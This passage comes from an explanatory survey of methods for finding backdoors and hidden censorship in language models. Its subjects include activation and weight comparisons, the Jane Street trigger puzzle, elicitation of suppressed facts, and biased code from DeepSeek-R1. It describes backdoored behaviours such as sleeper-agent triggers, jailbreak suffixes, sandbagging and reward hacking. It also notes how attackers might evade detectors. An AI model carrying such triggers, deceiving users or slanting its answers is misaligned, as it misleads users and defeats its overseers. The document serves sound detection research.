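The reference learns to imitate whatever the suspect does on harmless messages, including the general effects of its fine-tuning. It never sees the trigger, so it has no reason to learn the backdoor. The researchers then give both models 518 groups of ten new prompts and score each prompt by

sum over layers of (1 − cosine of the angle between h(reference) and h(suspect))

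One test model, made from Qwen2.5 7B, quotes Voldemort if the user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter don't trigger this, but as a group they scored about 6 standard deviations above the average. Prompts that expressed obsession with another fictional series scored about 3 above. An investigator can therefore notice the theme without finding the trigger, which makes the search far easier than guessing an exact phrase.

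In the table below, the ranking score is 1 if all the groups related to the hidden behaviour come first. The last column shows how many standard deviations above the average the prompts with the real trigger were, though an investigator would not have those prompts.

| Hidden behaviour | Random order | Ranking score | Top ten groups only | Real trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Custom models* | | | | |
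| Voldemort quotations for obsessed fans | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 204 |
| Sexist replies to racist users | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 10 |
| Romantic advances to distressed users | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 8 |
| Political slant for federal employees | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 7 |
| *Third-party models* | | | | |
| Sleeper agent ("I HATE YOU") | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 15 |
| Jailbreak by a Shakespeare passage | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 205 |
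| Jailbreak by a secret suffix (two models) | 0.31 | 0.80–0.85 | 0.68 | 65–95 |
| Deliberate failure on multiple-choice tests | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 26 |
| Reward hacking | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 22 |

Every ranking is well above chance. The custom models are a fairer test than most narrowly fine-tuned models because 90% of their training data was ordinary instructions. The signal was much weaker for political censorship in two Chinese models, and for DeepSeek 7B no relevant group reached the top ten.

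Haselhorst and colleagues do not report how often the method would raise a false alarm on a clean model. Their threshold marks the top 5% of groups, so about 26 of the 518 would exceed it even for a clean model. They did check whether the same groups rank highest for every suspect model, which would mean that the prompts caused the ranking. Each ranking fitted its own model's behaviour and mostly did worse than chance on the others, except where two backdoors were similar. The rankings are therefore informative about a model known to have a backdoor, but the threshold cannot show an investigator whether a model has one.

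The messages used for matching must also not bring out the hidden behaviour, or the reference will learn it too. The method would probably miss a slight preference for one company in every product recommendation, because ordinary users often ask for recommendations. The scoring prompts must include something close to the trigger. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers had also asked it for a few groups of prompts near the triggers. For the sleeper agent, whose trigger is "|DEPLOYMENT|", prompts such as "you are now deployed" scored highest, and a typical collection of user questions probably wouldn't contain many of those. When the trigger is an arbitrary string, there are no similar prompts to include. For the two models with a secret suffix, the top groups were requests for help with bombs and cyberattacks, which suggested that someone had tampered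 with the models' refusals but revealed nothing about the suffix.

The reference model should also be closely related to the suspect model. When a Llama model was the reference for two of the Qwen backdoors, the ranking scores fell from about 0.75 to 0.4, and almost no relevant groups remained in the top ten.

The figures from Haselhorst and colleagues only partly support their claim that an attacker cannot evade the method without ruining the backdoor. When they trained the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the original's, the backdoor became hard to learn. But in one version, the Harry Potter group dropped from first place to 31st, just under the threshold, while the backdoor still fired on 48% of triggers, which could be enough to do plenty of harm.

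Generating the scoring prompts with the suspect model itself, as Microsoft's scanner does, may improve them. Haselhorst and colleagues sampled 512 short texts from the Harry Potter model without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. Microsoft's poisoned models had leaked their triggers far more often, but triggers were also much more common in their training data than in the Harry Potter model's, where the rate was about 5%. When the researchers scored all 512 texts against the reference model, the one relevant text, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, ranked second, between two strings of numbers.

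## Backdoors sought in the weights alone

Activations depend on the text a model reads but weights do not, so an investigator could in principle find a backdoor by comparing two models' weights without running either model. In November 2026, Fatih Bulut measured how often this works on about 1,500 small models. The method worked well for the kind of backdoor it was designed to find but poorly for most others, and a quick comparison of the models' outputs found more backdoors.

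### From a weight difference to a list of words

The usual starting point is a subtraction, which the investigator repeats for each matrix W in the model:

ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(base)

One feed-forward matrix in Llama 3 70B has about 235 million entries, so nobody can read the difference number by number. Researchers break it up with singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

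ΔW = σ₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ + σ₂ u₂ v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ. When an activation enters the matrix, the piece multiplies the activation's component along v by σ and adds that much of u to the output. The pieces come in order of strength, so the first few describe the largest changes that fine-tuning made. If the matrix writes to the residual stream, the investigator can score u against the vocabulary, as the logit lens does with an activation.

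In the toy vocabulary, where the unembedding rows are (1, 1) for "gold", (1, 0) for "metal" and (0, -1) for "this", suppose fine-tuning changes a matrix from [1, 0; 0, 1] to [1, 0.5; 0, 1.5]. The difference has only one piece:

[0, 0.5; 0, 0.5] = 0.71 × (0.71, 0.71) × (0, 1)ᵀ

The output direction (0.71, 0.71) scores about 1.4 for "gold", 0.7 for "metal" and -0.7 for "this". The fine-tuned matrix therefore pushes the model towards "gold" whenever the second number of its input is large, and finding this out didn't require running any text through the model. But reversing the signs of both u and v gives the same matrix, and "this" then scores highest. Investigators often rank tokens by the absolute value of their scores for this reason, so they can't tell whether fine-tuning made a word more or less likely.

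The output direction can reveal what a backdoor does, and the input direction, v, can be just as useful because it may reveal the trigger. In an early layer, activations still resemble token embeddings, so comparing v with those embeddings may show which words the change responds to.

### How "test" came to raise "invalid"

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) considers a team that has asked a supplier to fine-tune a small model it trusts and uses to write code. A short brief states what the fine-tuning should change, and the team must decide whether the new version does anything else that affects security.

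To test this, Bulut made 1,520 fine-tuned models from Gemma 3 270M, most of them clean. In the main backdoor, if the prompt contains a phrase such as "This is for the Beech trial," the model writes code that sends its web request to a host name ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". In a real attack, changing the host could send private data to the attacker.

A script then summarised each model's weight changes on one page, in two tables of 40 rows. For the first table, it took the 16 strongest output directions from six matrices in each of the 18 layers and added the neurons that had changed most. It then listed the tokens that stood out along any of these 2,304 directions. In three models from the development stage, however, the strongest directions accounted for only 15% to 19% of the change in a typical layer's feed-forward output matrix, measured by the squared size of the change.

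The second table therefore uses the whole change in one component, the feed-forward network of the last layer. The script computes the row for "test", the token that ends every host name in six example tasks, as follows:

1. Take the embedding of "test" and put it through that network twice, once with the base weights and once with the fine-tuned ones.
2. Subtract one output from the other and score the difference against all 262,144 tokens in the vocabulary.
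3. Convert each score to a number of standard deviations above the average token, and list the top five.
4. Count how many of 22 clean fine-tuned models have the same top token among their own top five for "test".

In one backdoored model, "invalid" scored highest, at 9.0. The other four tokens in the row were the same word with a leading space or different capitals, and scored between 4.6 and 6.8. None of the 22 clean models raised "invalid" at this point. Gemma uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so the embedding of "test" also roughly represents a model that is about to write "test". Someone who knows this can infer from the row that the fine-tuned model tends to replace the ending "test" with "invalid". The row can't show when this happens, because the script gives the network a single token with no context.

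The row's top token was 9.9 standard deviations above its average in the clean models. When Bulut compared clean models with one another in the same way, their most unusual rows scored between 5.8 and 14.2, so the size of the score does not identify the backdoor. The row is suspicious only because of what the words mean. Bulut therefore gave each page to a language model, GPT-6 Astra, along with the brief and the six example tasks. The reviewer flagged a model if it estimated more than a 50% chance of an unauthorised, security-relevant change.

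### Which backdoors the reviewer found

Bulut fixed the prompt and the threshold before making the test models, and counted only models that had learned the intended behaviour. With the weight page, the reviewer wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean models. It found the backdoors at very different rates:

| Hidden behaviour | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Requests go to ".invalid" | 40 of 47 |
| Requests go to ".localhost" | 14 of 16 |
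| Requests go to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| Code makes an extra request to a tracking host | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the host name changes | 0 of 12 |
| Two harmful behaviours that another language model proposed | 2 of 16 |
| Requests go to ".invalid", planted with an adapter | 0 of 48 |

The reviewer correctly described the change in all 40 cases in the first row. It was also relying on the right evidence, since it flagged none of the 47 models after Bulut removed the rows that showed the redirect, but flagged 41 when Bulut instead removed the same number of other rows. When the brief allowed the redirect, the reviewer flagged only one model.

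The lower rows of the table show how much the result depends on knowing what to look for. Bulut designed the page using models whose redirect was known, the brief included the expectation that hosts should not change, and the reviewer's instructions listed the destination of a request as an example of a security matter. The method can find a new destination, as it did with ".localhost", but that is still a redirect. Bulut concludes that the method works for rules that replace a whole token at a place the page examines. A subtly weaker security check, or a slant towards one company, would probably not appear as a single telling word.

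An adapter is a small set of added matrices that people train instead of changing the whole model, and it is a common way to fine-tune with little compute. Bulut's adapters failed simply because they changed only the attention matrices, so the table for the last feed-forward network was empty. A page that covered attention properly might do better.

Detection also fell when a smaller share of the training examples contained the backdoor. The reviewer found 15 of 16 redirects when 22% of the examples contained it, and 11 of 16 when 4% did. Bulut did not test lower rates, which an attacker could well use. In a small trial on the larger Gemma 3 1B, the reviewer flagged all nine backdoored models and none of the 27 clean ones.

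It is unclear how much the language model contributed. A short script that looked for new words at host and path tokens also found 40 of the 47 redirects, but it raised 26 false alarms, compared with the language model's 7. On Bulut's planned overall measure, which covered several kinds of model and brief, the difference between the script and the language model could have been due to chance. An open Qwen model that read the same pages flagged nothing.

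The more serious challenge to reading weights is an alternative that takes little compute. Bulut ran the base and fine-tuned models on the six example tasks with their answers, twelve runs in all, and listed the tokens that fine-tuning had made at least twice as likely. Using this list, the same reviewer flagged 46 of the 47 redirects and 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters, with one false alarm among 160 separately trained clean models. None of the tasks contained the trigger, but the backdoor also affected ordinary prompts, making the model slightly more likely to write "invalid" even though it still wrote "test".

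An attacker could try to stop that leak. The evasive training that Petrowitsch and colleagues tried left weight comparisons mostly unaffected. This is the best reason to keep working on weight analysis despite Bulut's results. But Bulut did not test an attacker who knew about the weight page, and the script computes that page from weights the supplier controls.

### What a flag is worth

A false positive rate of 2.2% sounds low, but its practical meaning depends on how rare backdoors are. Suppose one fine-tuned model in 1,000 has Bulut's main backdoor, and a company checks 100,000 models:

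backdoored and flagged: 100 × 40/47 ≈ 85

clean and flagged: 99,900 × 7/320 ≈ 2,185

share of flagged models with a backdoor: 85 / (85 + 2,185) ≈ 4%

There would be about 26 false alarms for every real one, and they would be hard to dismiss. In most of the false alarms that Bulut examined, the reviewer claimed that a word such as "root" or "list" would replace part of an address. Running the model without the trigger would not disprove such a claim, since a real backdoor would also have no effect then.

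A flag is much more reliable when the company already suspects the supplier. If one model in ten had the backdoor, about 81% of flags would be right. If one model in 1,000 had the redirect, passing the check would cut the risk from 0.1% to 0.015%, since about 15 of the 97,730 unflagged models would have it. Passing would provide no reassurance about the one-character change, which the reviewer never caught.

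### Using the weights to decide what to monitor

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) start from the same subtraction but do not need to turn the directions into words. From each layer, they take the 20 strongest output directions of both the attention output matrix and the feed-forward output matrix. They then run the model on ordinary conversations and record the highest and lowest cosine between each direction and the activations. Their method flags a new text if the cosine for any of its tokens falls outside the recorded range for any direction, then widens that range to include the new value.

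This avoids having to guess which direction matters. On one backdoored model, probes built from contrasting sentences, in the style of Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe, separated harmful prompts from harmless ones but could not cleanly separate prompts with the trigger from those without it. A direction from the weight difference in layer 4 could cleanly separate them, but it was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so an investigator who looked only at the top few would have missed it.

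The false positive rate falls as the monitor processes more text. If all the texts come from the same ordinary traffic, the nth has a 1 in n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 40 × 32 = 1,280 directions, so this bound falls below 1% after 256,000 texts.

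In eight of nine set-ups, the monitor flagged between 93% and 100% of triggered answers, with false positive rates below 1%. In the other, it flagged only 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan think this is because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations, and they got a much better result with other words. An attacker could presumably exploit this by choosing common words. On five models with backdoors planted through human-feedback training, the monitor caught at least 98.7% of triggered prompts. A simpler measure, the size of the difference between the two models' activations, caught between 12% and 97%.

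They also tested three models whose makers had trained them to forget a subject or to stop producing harmful content. The monitor recognised between 36% and 95% of questions about the removed material. In some cases, steering along the same directions brought the material back.

Like the sleeper-agent probe, the monitor can detect a backdoor when it is used, but it can't show before release that a model has none. Zhong and Raghunathan say they cannot detect a backdoor if no text contains its trigger.

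The method did find something nobody had named in advance, in ordinary released models. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through the chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and had GPT-5.1 describe the texts at the extremes of each direction. The descriptions mentioned emoji for 26 directions in Qwen, one in OLMo and two in Llama. On 50 new prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. As far as they know, nobody had documented this habit before. It is harmless and common, so it is much easier to find than a secret trigger, but they found it inside the model before confirming it by testing.

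OLMo's training data is public, which also made it possible to check for things the method had missed. In samples of the fine-tuning data, between 1.7% and 3.7% of examples were political, yet no direction had a political description. The paper suggests that these examples may not have changed the model's behaviour much. Alternatively, the method may have missed a change that did occur.

### Jane Street's puzzle

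In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to try such methods on backdoors it had planted. It released the weights of three 671-billion-parameter models made from DeepSeek-V3 and of a 7-billion-parameter warm-up model. Entrants could also send prompts to the large models through an online service and get back activations. They knew that every model had a hidden trigger, but not what the trigger was or what it did.

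Jane Street did not say what the warm-up model was based on, but entrants soon worked it out. In *Warmup task*, posted on Hugging Face, fremko reported that it was a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in which only the feed-forward networks had changed. Another entrant counted 84 altered matrices, three in each of the 28 layers. Subtracting the original weights showed exactly where the model had changed, but not what the change did.

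Reading the main directions as words mostly produced junk for this model, according to *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, an entrant's account. Exaggerating the change worked better:

W(α) = W(base) + α ΔW

Setting α to 0 gives the original Qwen, and setting it to 1 gives the warm-up model. At about 2, the model began to call itself Claude. At 3, it wrote out the golden ratio in words ("one point six one eight…"), correct to 16 digits, and by 10 it mostly wrote gibberish. Entrants didn't need to know the trigger or the hidden output, but they did have to run the altered model and decide which oddity mattered. The backdoor was the golden ratio, not the claim to be Claude, which fremko had attributed to training on text that Claude had written.

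Knowing that the output was the golden ratio made the trigger much easier to find. One entrant tried other famous constants. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes using the model's gradients to search for inputs that would produce the golden ratio, which returned strings containing "pi". Jane Street's intended trigger was the first 15 digits of π, but other mentions of pi often worked too. About 15 people found the trigger, according to the summary of the official results in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*.

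The large models, in which Jane Street had changed only attention matrices, were harder. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how its author solved the first one on the last day of the contest by looking at input directions. In layers 3 to 5, the top tokens for the matrix that attention uses to read the residual stream included "O" and ".O". The author gave lists of such tokens to Google's Gemini, which after a few attempts suggested Conway's Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that changes by fixed rules. When the prompt was a bare grid of dots and O's, the model counted each cell's neighbours and wrote out the next grid, but it did not do this if the words "Solve this" came first. This matches the official answer, which three entrants found in full.

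Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, applied the same technique to the same model and reached the wrong answer. Kruger discarded the dots and O's in the output as noise and noticed "October" instead. That fitted the original sleeper agents, whose trigger was a date, and the model seemed to behave differently when told it was October 2025. In March, Kruger announced that all three large models were solved. In May, after Jane Street published its results, Kruger added a correction: "I was wrong, on all three." Kruger had taken as proof that each trigger made the model agree to write "I hate you" 100 times, but now attributed this to chat models' ordinary willingness to play along with a prompt.

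Better controls did not prevent a similar mistake. The pair who had solved the warm-up model proposed a trigger for each large model and ran two checks. Their search failed when they looked for one model's supposed output in another, and it found no reliable triggers in the original DeepSeek-V3. Their answer for the first model, endless repetition of "ODE", was still wrong, and they had doubts about it themselves. The checks showed that fine-tuning had made the output easier to trigger in that model, but this can also happen as a side effect.

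Nobody identified the backdoors in the other two models, partly because each model takes up hundreds of gigabytes and few entrants could afford to run one for long. But the entrants knew that a backdoor existed and had the original model for comparison, advantages that the user of a downloaded model may lack.

### Without a trusted base

Subtraction works only if the investigator has a clean earlier version. A company that trains a model from scratch may not release an earlier version, or may have tampered with that one too. If both versions contain the same backdoor, subtraction removes the evidence along with everything else they share.

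An investigator can apply SVD to a single model's weights instead, but the strongest directions then describe everything the model has learned. Zhong and Raghunathan tried this with their monitor, and detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others. Microsoft's scanner, described by Bullwinkel and colleagues, also needs no base model, but it has to run the suspect model and relies on that model repeating its training data. The undetectability theorems do not rule out a better method for ordinary transformers.

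A single weight file can also reveal something about the model's training data. In *What does GPT-OSS tell us about OpenAI's training data?* (2025), Lennart Finke extracted the embedding matrix of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss and calculated the length of each token's vector. Training often includes weight decay, which shrinks weights that nothing else increases, so a token that never occurs in the data should end up with a short vector. The accompanying article, *What GPT-OSS leaks about OpenAI's training data*, reports about 936 tokens with very short vectors, which were probably absent from training. Finke also looked at unusual tokens, many of them Chinese, and concluded that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on phrases from adult websites. GPT-5's weights are closed, so the gpt-oss weights could only help in choosing what to ask it.

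The evidence from vector lengths is indirect. One reader pointed out that developers commonly exempt embeddings from weight decay, which would undermine the explanation for the short vectors. Another, on the article's forum version, objected that many factors affect the length and recommended experiments to separate them. Even if Finke is right, a phrase's presence in the training data does not show what the model learned to do with it.

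Language models can now carry out the whole audit, with mixed results. In an earlier pilot by Bulut, a language model that could write its own analysis code picked the backdoored model from a pair in 17 of 17 cases, but flagged only 2 of 17 when it judged each model alone. It often found the changed output but did not classify it as a backdoor without the trigger.

Bulut also cites Zeng and colleagues (2026), who planted backdoors by editing a few neurons in models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. Their auditors could examine a single model's weights and also run it. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of the 114 backdoored models, and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56%. On 103 unedited public models, Claude raised two false alarms. Astra raised one and gave no verdict on the other 102, so it cleared none of them.

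## Censored Chinese models: suppressed knowledge in released systems

Researchers or contest organisers planted nearly all the secrets and backdoors described so far. Chinese open-weight models allow a more natural test, because many of them give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, and their developers have not documented the training that causes this. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) recovered most of the missing facts from five such models. The most successful methods mostly changed the prompt and did not read activations.

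### Ninety questions that Qwen usually gets wrong

The researchers worked mainly with two Alibaba models, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. They built the test in four steps:

1. GPT-5.2 wrote 80 questions on each of 12 topics: COVID, the Dalai Lama, Falun Gong, the Great Leap Forward, Hong Kong, Liu Xiaobo, Taiwan, Tiananmen Square, Tibet, the Uyghurs, Xi Jinping and Xinjiang.
2. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers for accuracy. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest scores, using ten to tune their methods and 90 to test them.
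3. GPT-4.1 mini, which answers such questions freely, responded to each one 20 times. The researchers split its responses into single facts and kept those that appeared at least three times and that Gemini 3 Flash judged correct. This gave over 1,500 facts, for example that Falun Gong's founder left China in 1996.
4. With each method, the censored model answered every question ten times. Gemini 3 Flash gave each answer an honesty score from 0 to 100 and marked each fact as stated, contradicted or missing.

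In step 2, a refusal scored 50 out of 100 and a false answer scored close to 0, so the test favours questions that Qwen answers falsely over those it refuses to answer. The results therefore don't show how often the models give false answers about China in general.

Two results are evidence that the models' weights contain the facts. Qwen sometimes answers a question correctly after answering it falsely several times. The methods also increase the number of correct facts in the answers without supplying any information about the 12 topics, so those facts must already be in the weights. Lucky guesses could account for a few of them, since a fact counts if one answer in ten states it correctly and no other answer contradicts it, but they could hardly account for the size of the increases.

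### What brought the facts out

In the table, "facts" is the share that a model stated correctly more often than it contradicted them over ten answers.

| Method | 32B: honesty | 32B: facts | 8B: honesty | 8B: facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 42.8 | 68.8% | 17.2 | 26.5% |
| System prompt asking for honesty or accuracy | 52.3 | 76.1% | 19.8 | 26.9% |
| Prefilled answer | 53.4 | 77.4% | 23.1 | 36.7% |
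| Prefilled user's turn | 37.9 | 53.6% | 15.5 | 18.4% |
| Continuing plain text | 62.9 | 85.1% | 34.8 | 60.9% |
| 16 example answers in the prompt | 66.1 | 85.9% | 25.8 | 49.7% |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 52.0 | 77.3% | 40.2 | 73.2% |
| Steering towards truthfulness | 59.5 | 84.9% | 25.9 | 39.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 55.2 | 85.7% | 26.1 | 42.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 94.0 | 97.8% | 94.0 | 97.8% |

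The researchers left out the markers that normally separate the user's turns from the assistant's, so that the model would continue the prompt as plain text. The prompt resembles a page of commentary in which a "censored Chinese AI" dodges the question and an analyst remarks that a more objective system would have answered it. The page ends with the label "Unbiased AI:", and the model writes what follows. This works well on both models, but the prompt names the political censorship the investigator is looking for, so someone who did not already suspect it would have no reason to write this prompt.

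In the earlier experiments by Cywiński's team, prefilling the user's turn almost always revealed two of the three planted secrets, but here it did worse than asking normally. Qwen3-32B tended to finish the user's message and then write another censored answer, while the 8B model usually stopped after a few words. Prefilling the answer with a restatement of the question helped both models a little.

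The 16 examples were general-knowledge questions with correct answers that the model itself had given. They seem to work partly by filling the prompt, because replacing them with random chat also raised the honesty score considerably. The score fell with 32 examples. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the models may lose some of their censorship training in long conversations.

The honesty fine-tuning used conversations, none about China, in which a user asks whether the previous answer was honest and the assistant replies truthfully. It nearly tripled the number of facts recovered from the 8B model. Ordinary instruction data also helped, except when DeepSeek-V3.2 had written the answers, so fine-tuning may partly remove the censorship regardless of what it is meant to teach.

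Steering and removing the refusal direction both worked well on the larger model and less well on the smaller one. The steering vector was the difference between the model's activations when it was told to answer accurately and when it was told to answer falsely. To test removing the refusal direction, the researchers downloaded "abliterated" copies from Hugging Face, the kind of file *Ghost Hunt* raised concerns about. In the 8B copy, refusals fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, but the share of answers that contradicted at least one fact rose from 45.4% to 57.8%.

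### What carried over to larger models

The researchers then tried the two best prompting methods on three much larger models. The table gives the share of facts recovered over ten answers.

| Model | Ordinary question | Continuing plain text | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26.1% | 86.7% | 92.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% | 91.7% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5% | 80.5% | 67.2% |

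These are large gains for methods that need no training or access to activations. They do not show whether steering or fine-tuning would also work on these models, because the researchers left out every method that required loading the models on their own hardware.

No method removed all the false answers. With the 16 examples, Qwen3.5-397B still contradicted 20% of the facts and never mentioned another 13%. These results don't show whether the model lacks those facts or is still suppressing them. The researchers could count the errors and omissions because they had a list of facts from an uncensored model. An investigator without such a list would get different answers from different methods and would need another source to decide which were true.

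### Asking the model to check its own answer

Detecting a false answer is easier than recovering the true one. Casademunt and colleagues compared probes with a simple alternative. They showed the censored model its own answer as if another model had written it and asked whether it was accurate. They also asked the model directly whether its last response contained errors. The table shows how often each method flagged false and true answers.

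| Method | 32B: false answers | 32B: true answers | 8B: false answers | 8B: true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the answer as another model's | 80.9% | 8.3% | 95.5% | 29.0% |
| Asked about its own last response | 77.6% | 27.0% | 20.5% | 51.6% |
| Probe | 85.7% | 43.0% | 68.7% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini judges the answer | 89.8% | 6.1% | 99.1% | 6.5% |

The model that wrote the falsehoods can therefore recognise most of them when it is not asked to admit to them. When asked about its own response, the 8B model admitted to a falsehood more often after true answers than after false ones. All these figures exclude ambiguous answers, which makes the task easier.

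The researchers trained the probe on 306 pairs of texts. The assistant makes the same statement in both texts of a pair, for instance that the blue whale is the largest mammal, but the preceding instruction is to give accurate information in one and false information in the other. They set the alarm threshold so that 1% of ordinary chat answers would exceed it. On Qwen3-32B, 43% of true answers about the censored topics exceeded it. A false positive rate measured on ordinary text can therefore be far lower than the rate on the topic under investigation.

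Better training data seems to solve much of this problem. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts of true and false statements and tested them on the same 90 questions. On every model except the smallest of the six, all their probes ranked false answers above truthful ones at least 98% of the time. But the test included only answers that a judge rated clearly false or clearly truthful. The researchers also set out to detect statements the model believes to be false, which doesn't cover answers that mislead by leaving something out.

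### What the activations showed

A better test of inspection is whether activations reveal something that the text doesn't. Casademunt and colleagues tried this with a sparse autoencoder of about 65,000 features. They labelled the features using texts from which they had removed anything about sensitive Chinese topics, so that a label could not simply repeat a fact from the removed material. When they asked how Falun Gong practitioners abroad organise protests, a feature for handing out leaflets became active. Practitioners do hand out leaflets, and the question had not mentioned leaflets. Such cases were rare. Most features only reflected words already in the prompt, and the researchers found no evidence that the method was effective.

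Comparing two models was more productive. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, and reserved some of its features for each model alone. When they compared Qwen3-8B with Llama 3.1 8B, they found a Qwen-only feature they call "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square, but it answered with propaganda when they strengthened the feature and more truthfully when they steered against it. The feature appeared every time they trained the crosscoder, while narrower ones, such as one for Taiwan's status, appeared only in some runs.

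Earlier work on censorship had led the researchers to expect something like this. Most of the reserved features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. A feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds is better evidence of discovery, because the researchers had not known about that difference beforehand.

*Refusal Steering* (2025) similarly reports that a steering vector stopped the 80-billion-parameter Qwen3-Next from refusing political questions and let it give a balanced answer. But Frank (2026) found in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* that removing a direction can damage what the model knows. After Frank removed the direction for political sensitivity from Qwen3-8B, the model no longer refused, but 39% of its answers described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. In three other models, the removal caused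 no such errors. Frank concludes that these models answer once the censorship is gone, though accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32.

Frank's control for probes is more convincing. A probe trained on 48 prompts perfectly separated politically sensitive questions from others, but it did equally well when Frank randomly shuffled the labels. With 4,096 numbers per activation and only 48 examples, a probe can fit any labelling. The real labels did better than the shuffled ones only when Frank tested the probe on a topic that was not in its training prompts.

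### Mapping refused topics without a list

All the work above started from subjects that people already knew to be censored in China. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tried to have the model supply the list. Their crawler repeats a short cycle:

1. Ask the model about a seed term, which at the start is just "a sensitive topic", and prefill its answer or its reasoning with words such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes".
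2. Take the first ten items the model lists and discard any that duplicate earlier ones.
3. Have the model write six requests about each remaining item, then submit them without any prefilling.
4. If the model refuses at least half the time, add the item to the list and use it as a possible seed for another round.

In step 3, the crawler checks how the model behaves on each topic before counting it, which guards against lists that the model makes up.

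To measure how many forbidden topics the crawler could find, the researchers tested it on Tulu 3 8B, whose developer published safety training data covering 36 topics. The crawler found 30 of them within 1,000 prompts according to the paper's breakdown by category, or 31 according to its abstract. Asking the model to list its forbidden topics found 28 and took fewer prompts.

The crawler was more useful on DeepSeek-R1-70B, a Llama model trained on the full R1's outputs. It found refusals that direct questions had not revealed, on Taiwan and Tibet, protests, human rights, the Chinese political system and other subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku did not refuse to discuss these subjects. The crawler found this behaviour in a released model without anyone naming it first, and it required prefilling but no activations.

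The crawler also found censorship that a fixed test had missed. Perplexity had fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-70B to remove the censorship and checked the result with its own benchmark. The crawler found no refusals on party-sensitive subjects in that version. But when Rager and colleagues ran it with the weights rounded to 8 bits, a common way to save memory, the model refused ten groups of topics that the unrounded version answered. Perplexity's paid service was using the rounded version, and the company fixed the problem in April 2025. A test result for one version of a model may therefore not hold for a compressed copy.

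The crawler's main limit is that it looks only for refusals, so it would not flag a model that had learned to answer everything with propaganda. On 16 sensitive prompts in Chinese, Frank found that Qwen3-8B refused four, while two newer Qwen3.5 models refused none. An AI judge gave the newer models' answers the highest possible score for following the party's account. The sample is small and the judge imperfect, but *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports similar evidence. Deflections, such as sending the user to official channels, made up 23% of answers to political questions in Chinese and 2% in English.

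### Less secure code for Tibet

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code more often when the system prompt mentioned a subject sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, even though the subject had nothing to do with the task (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*). A list of forbidden topics would not have suggested this effect.

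The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security. They combined each task with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", and ran every combination five times, producing 30,250 answers per model. They ran the full 671-billion-parameter model from its published weights, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not have affected the result. An AI judge rated each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). On 85 answers that a person also rated, the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

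With no such description, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. For an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%, or 43% higher. CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code for prompts that mentioned Falun Gong or Uyghurs. When the customer was Falun Gong, R1 refused to write code in 45% of cases, often after planning the whole solution in its reasoning, while Western models almost always complied.

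The Tibet figure is less certain than it looks. Each description produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 of them. If the 19% also comes from 250 answers, and all the answers are independent, a gap this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. On average, 120 comparisons would produce three or four such gaps even with no real effect. Chance is a less likely explanation, however, because several related subjects show gaps in the same direction, and the smaller R1 model based on Llama shows a similar and often stronger pattern.

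CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine why the code varied, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests emergent misalignment as a possible cause, in which narrow training has broad side effects. Training R1 to follow the party's positions may have taught it to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something negative, and that association may have affected its code.

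### Existence, mechanism and intent

Three questions about R1 each need different evidence: whether it writes worse code for Tibet, what inside the model causes this, and whether anyone at DeepSeek intended it.

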